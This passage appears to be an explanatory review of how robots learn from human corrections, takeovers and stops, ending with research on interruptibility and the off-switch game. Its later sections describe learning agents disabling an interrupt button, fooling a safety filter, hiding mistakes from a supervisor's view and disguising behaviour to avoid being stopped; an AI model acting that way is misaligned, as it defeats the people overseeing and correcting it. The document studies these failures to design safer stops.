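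The study used a simulated arm for safety, because some competing methods produced erratic movements. Afterwards, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended preferences. Nobody has yet tested how a physical robot using FLEX responds to live corrections.

The tasks also suited a language model, because participants had to convey preferences that the researchers had chosen and that most people share, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wants the arm to avoid a wooden bowl because it belonged to their grandmother, a language model without that information may generalise to the wrong objects or later remove the feature as irrelevant.

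A robot that works near people needs limits on that ability to remove features. If "keep away from hands" is an ordinary item on the list, the language model could delete it as irrelevant to a remark about a laptop. Speed and distance limits near people should therefore be kept outside the list, where no correction can change them.

Typed corrections are also easier to process than spoken ones because people have time to compose them and mean every sentence for the robot. In the laundry and coffee studies, people phrased corrections as polite requests, repeated themselves and talked to each other about what had gone wrong. A spoken version of FLEX would have to identify the corrections in this kind of speech before it edited anything.

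Many spoken corrections don't contain a reason. When Strazdas and colleagues' robot struggled to place a cube, most people steered it with directions such as "left". FLEX has no edit for such directions. It also ignores the "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop", because it doesn't use words to set weights. A robot could treat both kinds of phrase as substitutes for a push. "Left" would shift the path a little to the left, and "even further" would increase the weight on distance from the laptop.

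Words could clarify what a push was meant to change. If someone pushes an arm down and accidentally tilts the cup, the single-feature rule selects whichever feature changed more, which may be the wrong one. If they also say "lower", the software can update the height and leave the tilt alone. But the robot shouldn't require an explanation, because someone pushing the arm away from their tea may not have time to give one.

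## How can a robot learn from being taken over or left alone?

The neural networks in most current robots have no list of weights that a push could adjust. A takeover suits them better because it is recorded in the form they train on, camera images paired with arm movements. The recording includes the person's movements, the moments just before they stepped in, and the longer stretches when they left the robot alone. The simplest learning method uses only the person's movements.

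### Take over, record, retrain

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) try to fix a problem with an older method called DAgger, in which a half-trained policy and a human expert operate the machine together. At every time step, a weighted random choice determines whose action the machine carries out, but the computer records the expert's action either way. When a driver turns the wheel, sometimes nothing happens. Kelly and colleagues argue that people experience this as a delay and overcorrect, which makes the examples they provide worse.

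HG-DAgger, short for human-gated DAgger, gives the person full control for as long as they want it:

1. The robot acts by itself until the person judges that it has got into an unsafe situation.
2. The person takes over, steers the robot back to safety and hands control back.
3. The computer stores what the robot observed and what the person did, but only for the duration of the takeover.
4. After a batch of attempts, the software retrains the policy on the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far, and the loop starts again.

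Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Training began with 10,000 recorded expert actions, and each of five rounds of takeovers added as many as 2,000 more. The road test used a real car and simulated obstacles. The expert took over by turning the wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. The policy trained on demonstrations alone had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither.

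Judging by the published rates, the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. Over that distance, a policy that averages one collision per kilometre would have about a 37% chance of avoiding any. Kelly and colleagues accept that they had too little road data for firm conclusions. They also warn that their method is unsuitable where the person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

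### Learning from the rest of the attempt

A robot that trains only on takeovers learns how to get out of trouble, but not which of its own movements led to it. Spencer and colleagues address this with Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). They assume that the person has a range of acceptable behaviour in mind, leaves the robot alone while it stays within that range, and takes over as soon as it goes outside it.

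The robot learns a cost, Q(s, a), for taking action a in situation s, and always chooses the action with the lowest cost. Each part of the recording sets a condition on Q:

| Part of the attempt | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot left alone | Q(s, a) ≤ B | Good enough |
| Last steps before the takeover | Q(s, a) > B | Not good enough |
| Takeover | Q(s, person's action) < Q(s, any other action) | Do what the person did |

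Spencer and colleagues set the threshold B to zero and treat the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. If someone takes over the block-sorting arm after 60 steps, the first 45 count as good enough and the last 15 don't. The robot learns only that its first 45 steps were acceptable, so it doesn't have to imitate them and can still find something better.

The first two conditions don't use the person's movements. Spencer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a robot could learn from emergency stops alone to stay within the acceptable range almost as well as its software allows. This would suit the frightened grab at the forearm, where the timing is informative but the movement is a bad example.

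They tested EIL on a one-tenth scale car that had to take a sharp right turn, with one expert supervising:

| | HG-DAgger | EIL | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert steps needed to avoid all collisions | 223 | 311 | – |
| Total steps needed | 560 | 1,120 | – |
| Jerkiness of steering after training | 0.0217 | 0.0135 | 0.0114 |
| Average distance from obstacles | 0.44 m | 0.40 m | 0.68 m |

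On the real car, EIL needed more data to avoid collisions, although it had needed the least in simulation. Its advantage was smoother driving, with 38% less jerkiness. The HG-DAgger car weaved, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to a training set made up largely of abrupt rescues. But they started each method with only one complete demonstration, whereas Kelly and colleagues started with 10,000 expert actions. HG-DAgger might have weaved less with more ordinary driving in its training set.

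The choice of 15 steps matters more at a workbench than in a car. Spencer and colleagues chose it because their car planned 15 steps ahead, and they considered their expert's reaction time short by comparison. In the Yale study, people let the poorly performing robot finish about 95% of its path before correcting it. Suppose the block-sorting arm turns towards the wrong hole after 5 seconds and the person steps in after 14. If the software marks only the 3 seconds before the person steps in as bad, it records 6 seconds of movement towards the wrong hole as good enough.

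A designer could leave a gap between the two labels, so that behaviour some way before a takeover counts neither for nor against the robot. This would discard some useful approval but avoid approving the start of a mistake. It wouldn't help when a user fails to correct a mistake, because no takeover marks the attempt as a failure.

### Estimating the chance that someone steps in

EIL treats every moment without an intervention alike, but some are more informative than others. Leaving the robot alone is much stronger evidence of approval from someone who could stop a mistake by lifting a finger than from someone who would first have to put down a heavy box. Korkmaz and Bıyık's method, MILE, takes this into account by estimating how likely the person was to step in at each moment.

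Their estimate depends on how good the person thinks each action is, what they expect the robot to do, and how much effort a takeover costs them:

P(steps in) = Σ P(person would choose a) × Φ(Q(a) − Q_expected − c)

Here, unlike in EIL, a higher Q is better. Q(a) is the value of an action to the person, Q_expected is the average value of what they expect from the robot, and c is the effort. The sum runs over all the actions that the person might choose. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people usually choose good actions but sometimes err:

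P(person would choose a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q(a′))

Suppose the red hole is worth 2 to the person and the yellow hole 0. By the second formula, the person would choose red 88% of the time. The first formula then gives:

| Person's belief that the robot will choose yellow | Effort, c | Chance that they step in |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 62% |
| 10% | 1 | 19% |
| 75% | 2 | 27% |

In the second row, the person trusts the robot and probably won't step in, even if it is about to make a mistake. In the third, they expect a mistake but often let it happen because a takeover is too much trouble. An awkward control therefore makes the lack of a takeover less informative and the robot less safe.

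The robot doesn't know the person's values or expectations, so the software trains two networks. One is the robot's new policy, which also serves as the estimate of what the person would do. The other estimates what the person expects from the robot. Training reduces the sum of two equally weighted errors: the error in predicting whether the person steps in, measured at every moment, and the error in predicting how they move, measured only when they step in.

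If the software predicts a takeover and none comes, it can adjust either network. It can infer that the robot's action was better than estimated, or that the person expected a better one. The second explanation would fit a visitor who didn't anticipate the mistake. But Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people know roughly what the robot will do, and they showed participants three of its attempts beforehand to make this more likely.

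In one test of MILE, a robot arm had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The starting policy couldn't do the task. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the arm succeeded 80% of the time, while the other methods compared, including HG-DAgger, improved little. The simulated tests were easier for MILE because the simulated supervisors followed the same formula that MILE uses to interpret them.

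Ten people aged 20 to 28 then supervised the real arm. They had control 30 to 40% of the time, so always predicting that they would not step in would be right 60 to 70% of the time. MILE predicted takeovers better than this, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. Most participants rated the robot's improvement as adequate, but they rated only robots trained with MILE, so they may have been just as satisfied with another method.

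### What supervisors responded to

EIL and MILE assume people react when a robot behaves badly and then show it something better. The eight people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study only partly fit these assumptions. All eight had controlled robots remotely before. They watched a simulated arm through two camera views and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a desktop knob that moves in three dimensions.

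The researchers first checked whether people took over when the robot's current action was poor. By the estimate of their reference network, the robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times. The difference was in progress. The network also estimates V, how close the robot is to success, and V had usually levelled off or fallen before a takeover. The researchers turned this into a rule:

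P(steps in) = α if V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here, k sets how far back the data used by the rule goes, δ is the least progress a supervisor will tolerate, and α and β are the chances of a takeover with and without a stall. On new data, the rule identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, but only 17.5% of the interventions it predicted were correct. A rule based on single bad actions identified 45%, and 11.4% of its predicted interventions were correct. Randomly predicting interventions at their true rate scored 8.4% on both measures.

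Stalled progress is therefore the best of these explanations, but five in six of its predictions were wrong. The study may also have encouraged people to watch for stalls. Its published procedure describes participants stepping in when the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, the instruction accounts for some of the result.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) describes a similar pattern, in which people tend to take over when the robot has difficulty getting into a bottleneck, such as closing the gripper around a block, and hand back control once they are through it. Its method gives these takeovers extra weight in training. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this weighting by drawing half of its training examples from takeovers. If takeovers made up 20% of the data, each moment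 of a takeover would get four times the weight of any other moment.

If people wait for a stall before they intervene, their silence may only mean that the robot was still making progress, not that each movement was right. When a gripper drifts sideways and recovers, the user may not react, yet EIL would record every step of the drift as good enough. MILE has a related problem because it uses only the current situation, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait until the robot has failed in a way that can still be corrected.

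The corrections were also less helpful than these methods assume. The reference network rated the human's action above the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Reaching the goal would take about 3.2 times as many steps after an average human action during a takeover as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. Takeovers left the robot further from success than before in 30.1% of cases.

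Even if the grading network is somewhat unfair to people, a robot that copies every movement in a takeover will copy many poor ones.

### Using corrections as hints

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, encourages the robot to explore actions like those people took, without requiring it to copy them exactly. The robot receives its usual reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus, b, for each step of a takeover. The bonus makes the person's actions look promising, so the robot tries similar ones and finds out whether they work.

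A simple bonus for each takeover would make the robot's mistakes look valuable. Reinforcement learning passes value back from a reward to the steps leading to that reward, and the robot's mistake leads to the takeover.

Q-OIL avoids this with two estimates of value, called critics:

task critic: Q_task ← r + γ × Q_task(next step)

optimistic critic: Q_opt ← r + b + γ × Q_task(next step)

Here, r is the task reward, γ slightly discounts later rewards, and b is zero outside takeovers. The optimistic critic guides the policy, but it takes the value of the next step from the task critic, which never receives the bonus.

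Suppose b is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The arm turns towards the yellow hole, and the person takes over at the next step. Neither step has earned any task reward yet. With a single critic, the person's action is worth 0.5 and the wrong turn before it is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. With two critics, the person's action is worth the same 0.5, but the wrong turn is worth 0.

Training also mildly encourages the policy to imitate the person, with a weight of about 0.1. The bonus should matter less as the robot improves, because takeovers become a smaller share of its recorded experience. In a short training run, though, many recorded steps may still include the bonus.

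Four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL achieved the highest success rates with fewer interventions than the other methods. The researchers also had a real arm put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg, and they report success rates 10 to 50% higher and almost 30% less human effort. One person supervised all the training on the real arm, so the result might not hold for supervisors with other habits.

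### Training large robot models on takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues also applied Q-OIL to a VLA on a robot with two arms. They left the large network unchanged after a short round of training on demonstrations. A smaller network learned adjustments from takeovers, which the robot added to the VLA's planned movements. For comparison, they trained the same system without the bonus:

| | Without the bonus | Q-OIL |
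|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% |
| Poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 30% | 70% |
| Training time under human control, backpack | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Training time under human control, coffee | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The first row covers 30 attempts per method, so chance in the final test can't explain that gap. The second row covers only 10 per method, so the difference between three successes and seven could easily be luck. The published takeover counts for the backpack suggest that each method was trained only once, so the backpack gap might also reflect how well each training run happened to go.

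Other work on VLAs differs in how reliable it assumes the operator to be. *PACER* (2026), a paper on robots that take products apart, groups π*0.6 with SOP, which also trains on both takeovers and unaided attempts. During training, π*0.6 labels every human correction as good. That assumption is harder to defend for a humanoid, because the operator has to control its whole body and its fingers at once. According to *ROVE* (2026), such takeovers are often hesitant, inefficient or wrong. Its method therefore learns to estimate the value of what happened in recordings of mixed quality, and uses the estimate to train the VLA. *ROVE* reports better results than every method in its comparison, with further gains over repeated rounds.

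A robot can also learn more from the parts of a correction that are consistent across people. *BEE* trains a model to predict how a person would correct each movement that a VLA proposes, and how much corrections vary in each direction. It weights each direction by the inverse of the predicted variance (1/σ²). If corrections have a standard deviation of 0.5 cm in height and 2 cm sideways, height gets 16 times the weight. The robot then stays close to the corrected height but has more freedom to move sideways.

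*OopsieRecover* looks for the reason behind a takeover instead of retraining the VLA. A model that links images and language proposes explanations, and the software tests them. Each explanation becomes a penalty that applies only under certain conditions, such as a penalty for tilting a mug while the robot is putting it down. Without that condition, the penalty would also discourage the robot from tilting the mug to pour. The robot uses these penalties to steer the VLA's movements as it works.

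### Sharing control during a correction

Poor corrections can come from the way people take over, not only from what they know about the task. In HG-DAgger, they suddenly have to steer the whole arm. Smith and colleagues let the robot keep helping. Their method, BlenDAgger, combines the two movements:

executed movement = (1 − α) × person's movement + α × robot's movement

The robot's share, α, runs from 0 to 1. The software calculates it separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, because people rarely control all of them at once. Its target is:

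α = f(S, M) × f(C, M), where f(w, M) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (w − M − 0.5)))

S measures how closely the directions of the two movements match, from −1 to 1. C is the robot's confidence, which is high when the scene resembles its training data, and M is how strongly the person moves the controller, from 0 to 1. If the robot is confident (C = 0.9) and the person moves the controller gently (M = 0.2) in the direction the robot was already going (S = 1), the robot's share is about 84%. The share falls almost to zero if the person moves the controller just as gently at right angles to the robot's movement, or at full strength in any direction.

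The robot learns from the blended movement, which is partly its own. Two of the researchers collected five rounds of data with each method on two real tasks. A robot arm trained with BlenDAgger scooped almonds successfully in 50% of attempts and put a can in a cupboard in 70%, compared with 15% and 40% for HG-DAgger. Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but BlenDAgger was also ahead after every earlier round.

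Smith and colleagues then recruited people without robotics expertise. They excluded one of the 15 participants for reporting the highest level of experience, which left 14. Each participant did one of the two tasks with both methods, in an order that varied between people. The results are Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference between the methods and no difference. Smith and colleagues count values above 3 as evidence for a difference, values below 0.33 as evidence against one, and anything in between as inconclusive:

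| Measure | Bayes factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time on successful attempts | 13.32 | Faster with BlenDAgger |
| Steps spent correcting | 20.48 | Fewer with BlenDAgger |
| Success while collecting data | 0.63 | Inconclusive |
| Workload | 0.54 | Inconclusive |
| Knowing when to correct | 0.43 | Inconclusive |
| Willingness to intervene | 0.60 | Inconclusive |
| Feeling that the robot helped | 0.63 | Inconclusive |
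| Perceived smoothness | 0.26 | Evidence against a difference |

Blending saved people time, but there is no evidence that they found it easier or preferred it. The result for smoothness is surprising because the robot's movements changed 57% less abruptly at the start and end of corrections. These smoother transitions may help the learning software more than the person.

The participants' data also trained better policies with BlenDAgger than with HG-DAgger in three of four comparisons. On the almond task, training on their HG-DAgger corrections reduced full success to 0% in both rounds, while BlenDAgger improved it. But the gains were smaller than with the researchers' data. The second round also started from a policy trained on expert corrections, so the study doesn't show what happens when newcomers supervise a robot over successive rounds.

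A robot that keeps part of the control during a correction could be dangerous if it is moving towards someone. The robot kept an average of 57% of the control while participants corrected it. In a simulated task, BlenDAgger took 0.20 seconds to follow the person's command closely, compared with 0.15 seconds for HG-DAgger. When the robot kept a fixed half of the control, this took 1.15 seconds, during which an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel 29 cm. Designers should therefore avoid a fixed share, and a stop should bypass the blending.

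### Should the robot ask for help?

In all these methods, somebody has to notice the problem. A robot could instead ask for a takeover when it is unsure. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the designer set a budget for human interventions, then decides when to ask based on how unfamiliar and how risky the situation is.

A robot can use people's takeovers to set the level of doubt at which it should ask for help. Kelly and colleagues measured doubt by training several networks on the same data and comparing the actions they proposed. Doubt is low if all the networks would place the gripper within a millimetre of the same spot, and high if their choices are centimetres apart. To set the threshold, the researchers recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these values, when the policy was closest to its final form.

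In simulation, cars that started with doubt below this threshold had about one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as cars that started above it, and left the road one-twentieth as often. Kelly and colleagues used the threshold only to assess the finished policy. They suggested that later systems use it to switch to a safer controller, but a robot could equally use it to call a person.

Asking helps only if the robot is uncertain when it is wrong. If people have repeatedly left the arm alone while it dropped red blocks in the yellow hole, networks trained to count a lack of intervention as approval will become confident in that mistake. Their predictions will agree and the scene will look familiar, so the robot won't ask. A person who knows the rule can still see that the block is in the wrong hole.

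Spencer and colleagues object to robots that decide when to hand over control, because people then have to respond on the robot's schedule, and frequent switching can make the robot unstable. This is a serious problem for a moving car, but an arm at a workbench can usually stop before it asks, giving the person as long as they need to look at the scene. Jiang and colleagues' participants also mostly preferred a robot that asks. Limiting the number of questions would still be sensible, since someone who gets too many will start answering without looking.

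The two approaches can work together, with the robot asking when it is unsure and the person able to take over at any time. But the software should then infer less from the person not intervening. Someone who expects the robot to ask has less reason to watch it, so leaving it alone no longer shows that they approved of what it did, or even saw it. An answer to a question is much clearer. If the arm stops over the yellow hole and asks "Is this the right one?", a "yes" is better evidence than many uninterrupted attempts.

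## Can a learning robot come to avoid being stopped?

Training makes a robot more likely to repeat whatever has earned it a high score. If a stop lowers the score, the robot tends to learn behaviour that leads to fewer stops. It might do the task better, or it might become harder to supervise, for example by working where the person can't see the board.

Some methods deliberately penalize a robot for being stopped, but a stop can also lower its reward unintentionally. The reward that Amin and colleagues use for π*0.6 subtracts one point for every time step. If time steps kept counting while someone held the robot still, a hold of 50 steps would subtract 50 points, and training would steer the robot away from whatever it was doing when people tend to stop it. Designers can avoid this by not counting the steps during a hold.

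### Treating each intervention as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains robots on the timing of human interventions. The step just before an intervention scores −1, and every other step scores 0. The robot gets no separate reward for completing the task.

The reasoning is that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Suppose a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while a car that loses a point for the intervention learns to avoid such situations.

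If the block-sorting arm trained this way, three attempts might score as follows:

| What the arm does with a red block | Does the person step in? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Puts it in the red hole | No | 0 |
| Heads for the yellow hole in plain view | Yes | −1 |
| Puts it in the yellow hole while its forearm hides the board | No | 0 |

The correct placement and the hidden mistake score the same, so the reward gives the robot no reason to prefer one to the other.

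The robot also scores higher if an intervention comes later. Luo and colleagues discount later rewards by 1% per step, and an attempt on their real robot lasts up to 50 steps. A penalty on the last step therefore counts about 0.61 times as much as one on the first (0.99⁴⁹). A mistake that takes longer to notice lowers the robot's score less, even if the person always catches it.

What the robot learns also depends on what makes people step in. Supervisors in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study tended to take over when progress stalled. Under such supervisors, an arm might lose a point for pausing to check for a hand but not for moving smoothly towards the wrong hole. A robot that could choose its own words might also learn to plead, since pleading worked on some people in Horstmann and colleagues' study.

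### What the RLIF experiments measured

Luo and colleagues tested the method on a real seven-joint robot arm. An operator watched it and took over by touching a 3D mouse. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 trials.

Simulated tests of RLIF varied the supervisor's skill and how well it chose when to intervene. In a task where a robot hand had to rotate a pen, with a very poor supervisor at about 10% of the reference skill level, RLIF succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 29% for HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's movements. When the same supervisor intervened at random, RLIF's success rate fell to 28%. Timing also mattered in a walking task, where RLIF with one weak supervisor scored 103 if the supervisor judged the robot's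 actions accurately and 34 if it judged them badly.

The researchers counted successes separately from interventions, and the results clearly show that the real robot arm learned the tasks. A robot that had only learned to hide its mistakes would not have inserted the peg. In the simulated pen task, interventions became rarer as success rose, which is what designers would hope for.

But the robots in these experiments had little opportunity to become harder to supervise. The real arm's two cameras were on its gripper, so it probably couldn't see where the operator was looking. The simulated supervisors compared the estimated value of the robot's action with that of their own, and the robot could not block their view. Luo and colleagues did not test whether people became worse at catching the trained robot's remaining mistakes.

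*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) has a similar gap. It trained a wheeled robot to drive along pavements while a person followed with a remote control and switched off the robot's autonomous mode if it hit something or entered the street or a driveway. The data covered 17.4 km and 1,926 disengagements, about one every 9 metres. A neural network learned to predict which steering commands would lead to a disengagement, and the robot chose the commands with the lowest predicted risk. Avoiding disengagements was the robot's only objective in the experiments.

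Kahn and colleagues explicitly assume that if the robot can learn to avoid disengagement, it will also do the task. That was reasonable for their robot, which had a forward-facing camera and chose only its heading, so it had little information about the person behind it and couldn't speed away. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018) had earlier rewarded a real car for the distance it travelled before its safety driver took control. A robot with arms, a voice and a view of its supervisor would have many more ways to avoid an intervention.

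Simulated learners can learn to avoid being stopped. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a program moves around a grid and collects reward on a blue square, and people can interrupt it with a button. If they use the button during training, the program learns to take a detour to disable it and then return to the square. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) cites another program that learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

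### Learning rules that ignore stops

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) look for ways to keep human interruptions from biasing what a robot learns. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it gets no reward. These shutdowns reduce the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid the more important job, even though it never resists being shut down.

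They call a robot safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning, the method that Sophie used in the cake-baking game, and a similar method called Sarsa both estimate the value of an action from what comes next:

Q-learning: reward now + γ × value of the *best* next action

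Sarsa: reward now + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

Suppose γ is 0.9, going outside earns nothing by itself, and the next action is either carrying a box (worth 1) or a forced shutdown (worth 0). For a single trip, Q-learning values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, however often it rains. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by using the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

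Both remedies require the software to record a stop as an action that someone imposed on the robot. If it recorded the shutdown as a poor result of carrying the box, a robot using Q-learning would also learn to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted attempts can also bias learning. For example, if people stop an arm whenever it swings too close to them, the remaining recordings would include only the fast swings that went well.

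Their proof for Q-learning depends on several conditions:

- The reward is already right for the task.
- The robot can always get from any situation to any other, and it never stops trying every action in every situation.
- During training, the robot sometimes ignores a stop command, with a probability that falls towards zero.

RLIF breaks the first condition by design, because it uses the interventions as its reward. A learning rule that ignored the takeover itself would still respond to the −1 reward for it. The second condition doesn't hold on a real workbench, where a robot can't undo a broken cup or a crushed finger.

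The third condition conflicts with safety. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the chance of ignoring a stop after t steps is c / log t, where the designer chooses c between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the robot would still ignore about 7% of stops after a million steps. A smaller c reduces this chance, but no finite amount of training brings it to zero. The proof does not cover a robot that obeys every stop, because there may be actions it never gets to finish. It is better for the robot to lack that experience if the actions would have injured someone.

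Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to other learning rules and distinguish two ways of avoiding a stop. The robot can change its surroundings, for example by disabling a switch beforehand, or it can adjust its behaviour so as not to trigger the stop, for example by looking harmless to an overseer. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises their results in similar terms:

| Learning rule | Incentive to change its surroundings | Incentive to disguise its behaviour |
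|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the whole policy by total reward, as in evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Sarsa, with the action actually taken | Yes | No |
| Sarsa, with the action the robot would have chosen | No | No |
| Q-learning | No | No |

The rules in the last two rows ignore interference, but they also ignore other changes to the robot's actions, so a robot using them would not learn to avoid damaging its own motors.

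### A robot that is unsure of its goal

Safe interruptibility aims to keep stops from affecting what a robot learns. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would do better by letting a person switch it off. Their robot tries to maximise an action's value to the person, U, but is unsure what U is. It has three choices:

| Robot's choice | Result |
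|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the person | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U if the person allows it, 0 if they switch the robot off |
| Switch itself off | 0 |

Suppose the arm is holding a block and estimates a 75% chance that the person wants it in the red hole. A correct placement is worth 1 and a wrong one −2, so acting at once is worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 on average. If the person always makes the right choice, waiting for them to decide is worth 0.75 on average, 0.5 more than acting at once, because they allow the good placement and prevent the bad one.

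If the robot were certain of U, a perfect supervisor would add nothing, and one who made mistakes would only reduce the score. The robot also gains nothing from waiting if the switch goes off at random, as if lightning had struck it. For a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(override)

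Here, π′ measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and P(override) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The gain from waiting increases with the robot's uncertainty and with how well the person's choices follow the value of the action. Their example where waiting doesn't help is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

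Designers can't simply maximize a robot's uncertainty, because the robot would then be of little use. The uncertainty must also be about what the person wants. A neural network may represent uncertainty about whether a grasp will succeed, but none about whether the robot should pick up the block.

The game covers a single decision and assumes that the robot learns about U only from the person's choice. A robot with cameras usually has other sources of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might gain by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself.

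### The cost of obeying an imperfect person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the person wants and then acts on its best estimate. The paper proves that with an accurate model of the person, the second robot does at least as well on average, and that the two are equal only if the person never gives a bad order. As the second robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the person. The obedient robot's disadvantage therefore grows with the number and size of the person's mistakes.

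The result can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with only the relevant ones, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

One of their small examples shows how a missing feature can rule out a stop. A robot chooses between three actions and scores each with a weighted sum of two features. Suppose the actions are these:

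| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 1 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |
| Go back | −1 | −1 |

Carrying on scores highest if the weights sum to more than zero, and going back scores highest if they sum to less. No weights make stopping the single best action. When the person says "stop", no weights can account for the command, and the robot chooses another action. The robot's features may not include the hand beside the hole.

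Milli and colleagues suggest a check for this. The robot obeys every order for an initial period and records how often its own method, given only a first order, would have led it to follow that order. If it would not nearly always have done so, the robot is probably missing features and should go on obeying. In their simulation, a period of ten orders improved the robot with missing features and did no lasting harm to the robot with a complete list of features. They conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

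### When is it worth allowing stops?

A simple calculation connects this theory to how people behave. Suppose a successful attempt is worth 1, a failure costs L, and a stopped attempt is worth 0. The robot would succeed with probability q. The person stops a share f of the attempts that would have succeeded and misses a share m of those that would have failed. The average values are:

without stops: q − L(1 − q)

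with stops: q(1 − f) − L(1 − q)m

Allowing stops is better when the successes they waste are worth less than the failures they prevent:

q × f < L × (1 − q) × (1 − m)

This is a version of the off-switch game with only two possible values of U. As an illustration, take f = 0.098 and m = 0.028, the published rates for the good robot in the Yale study. The smallest L that justifies allowing stops is then:

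| Robot's success rate, q | L must exceed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 0.3 |
| 95% | 1.9 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 101 |

The better the robot, the more harmful its failures must be to justify the interruptions. If a block in the wrong hole loses as many points as a correct placement gains (L = 1), a robot that succeeds 99% of the time would score 0.98 per attempt without stops and 0.89 with them. If a failure injures someone's hand and L is 1,000, the robot would score −9.0 without stops and 0.6 with them.

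The possible labelling error in the Yale study hardly matters here. If the good robot's miss rate was really 11.3%, the thresholds at 75% and 99% become 0.33 and 11. A bigger problem is that people watching a nearly perfect robot may pay less attention than the Yale participants did. If they missed 90% of its failures, the threshold at 99% would rise from 10 to 97. The participants were also guiding the arm to a hole, and guidance can rescue an attempt, while a stop in this calculation only ends it.

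### Keeping the stop outside the robot's control

A designer could use this calculation to decide how readily a person should interrupt a robot. Letting the robot use it to decide whether to obey would be a mistake, because the robot would have to rely on its own estimates of q and L. For example, a robot might have a true success rate of 75% but estimate it at 99%. With L = 1, people's stops are worth about 0.17 per attempt, but the robot would calculate a value of −0.09 and ignore them. It would be most likely to reject a stop when it was overconfident, which is when the person's judgement is most useful.

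The calculation also uses one average penalty for all failures, while a person presses stop because of what is happening in front of them. A robot without a feature for hands would treat an attempt that is about to crush a hand as an ordinary misplaced block. A person can restart a stopped robot but can't reverse an injury. People also can't safely put a hand on the board unless they know the stop will work every time.

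The stop should therefore bypass the policy and act directly on the motors, as a hardware emergency stop does. Once someone has told the robot to continue, it can still use a learned estimate of what the person wants to choose what to try next.

Preventing a robot from overriding a stop doesn't remove its incentive to avoid being stopped. A robot trained to reduce interventions could still learn to work where its forearm blocks the person's view or where the person can't reach it. Designers could measure task success separately from stops and check whether people miss a larger share of failures as training continues. If stops become rarer but failures don't, the robot may have become harder to supervise, or the person may just be tired.

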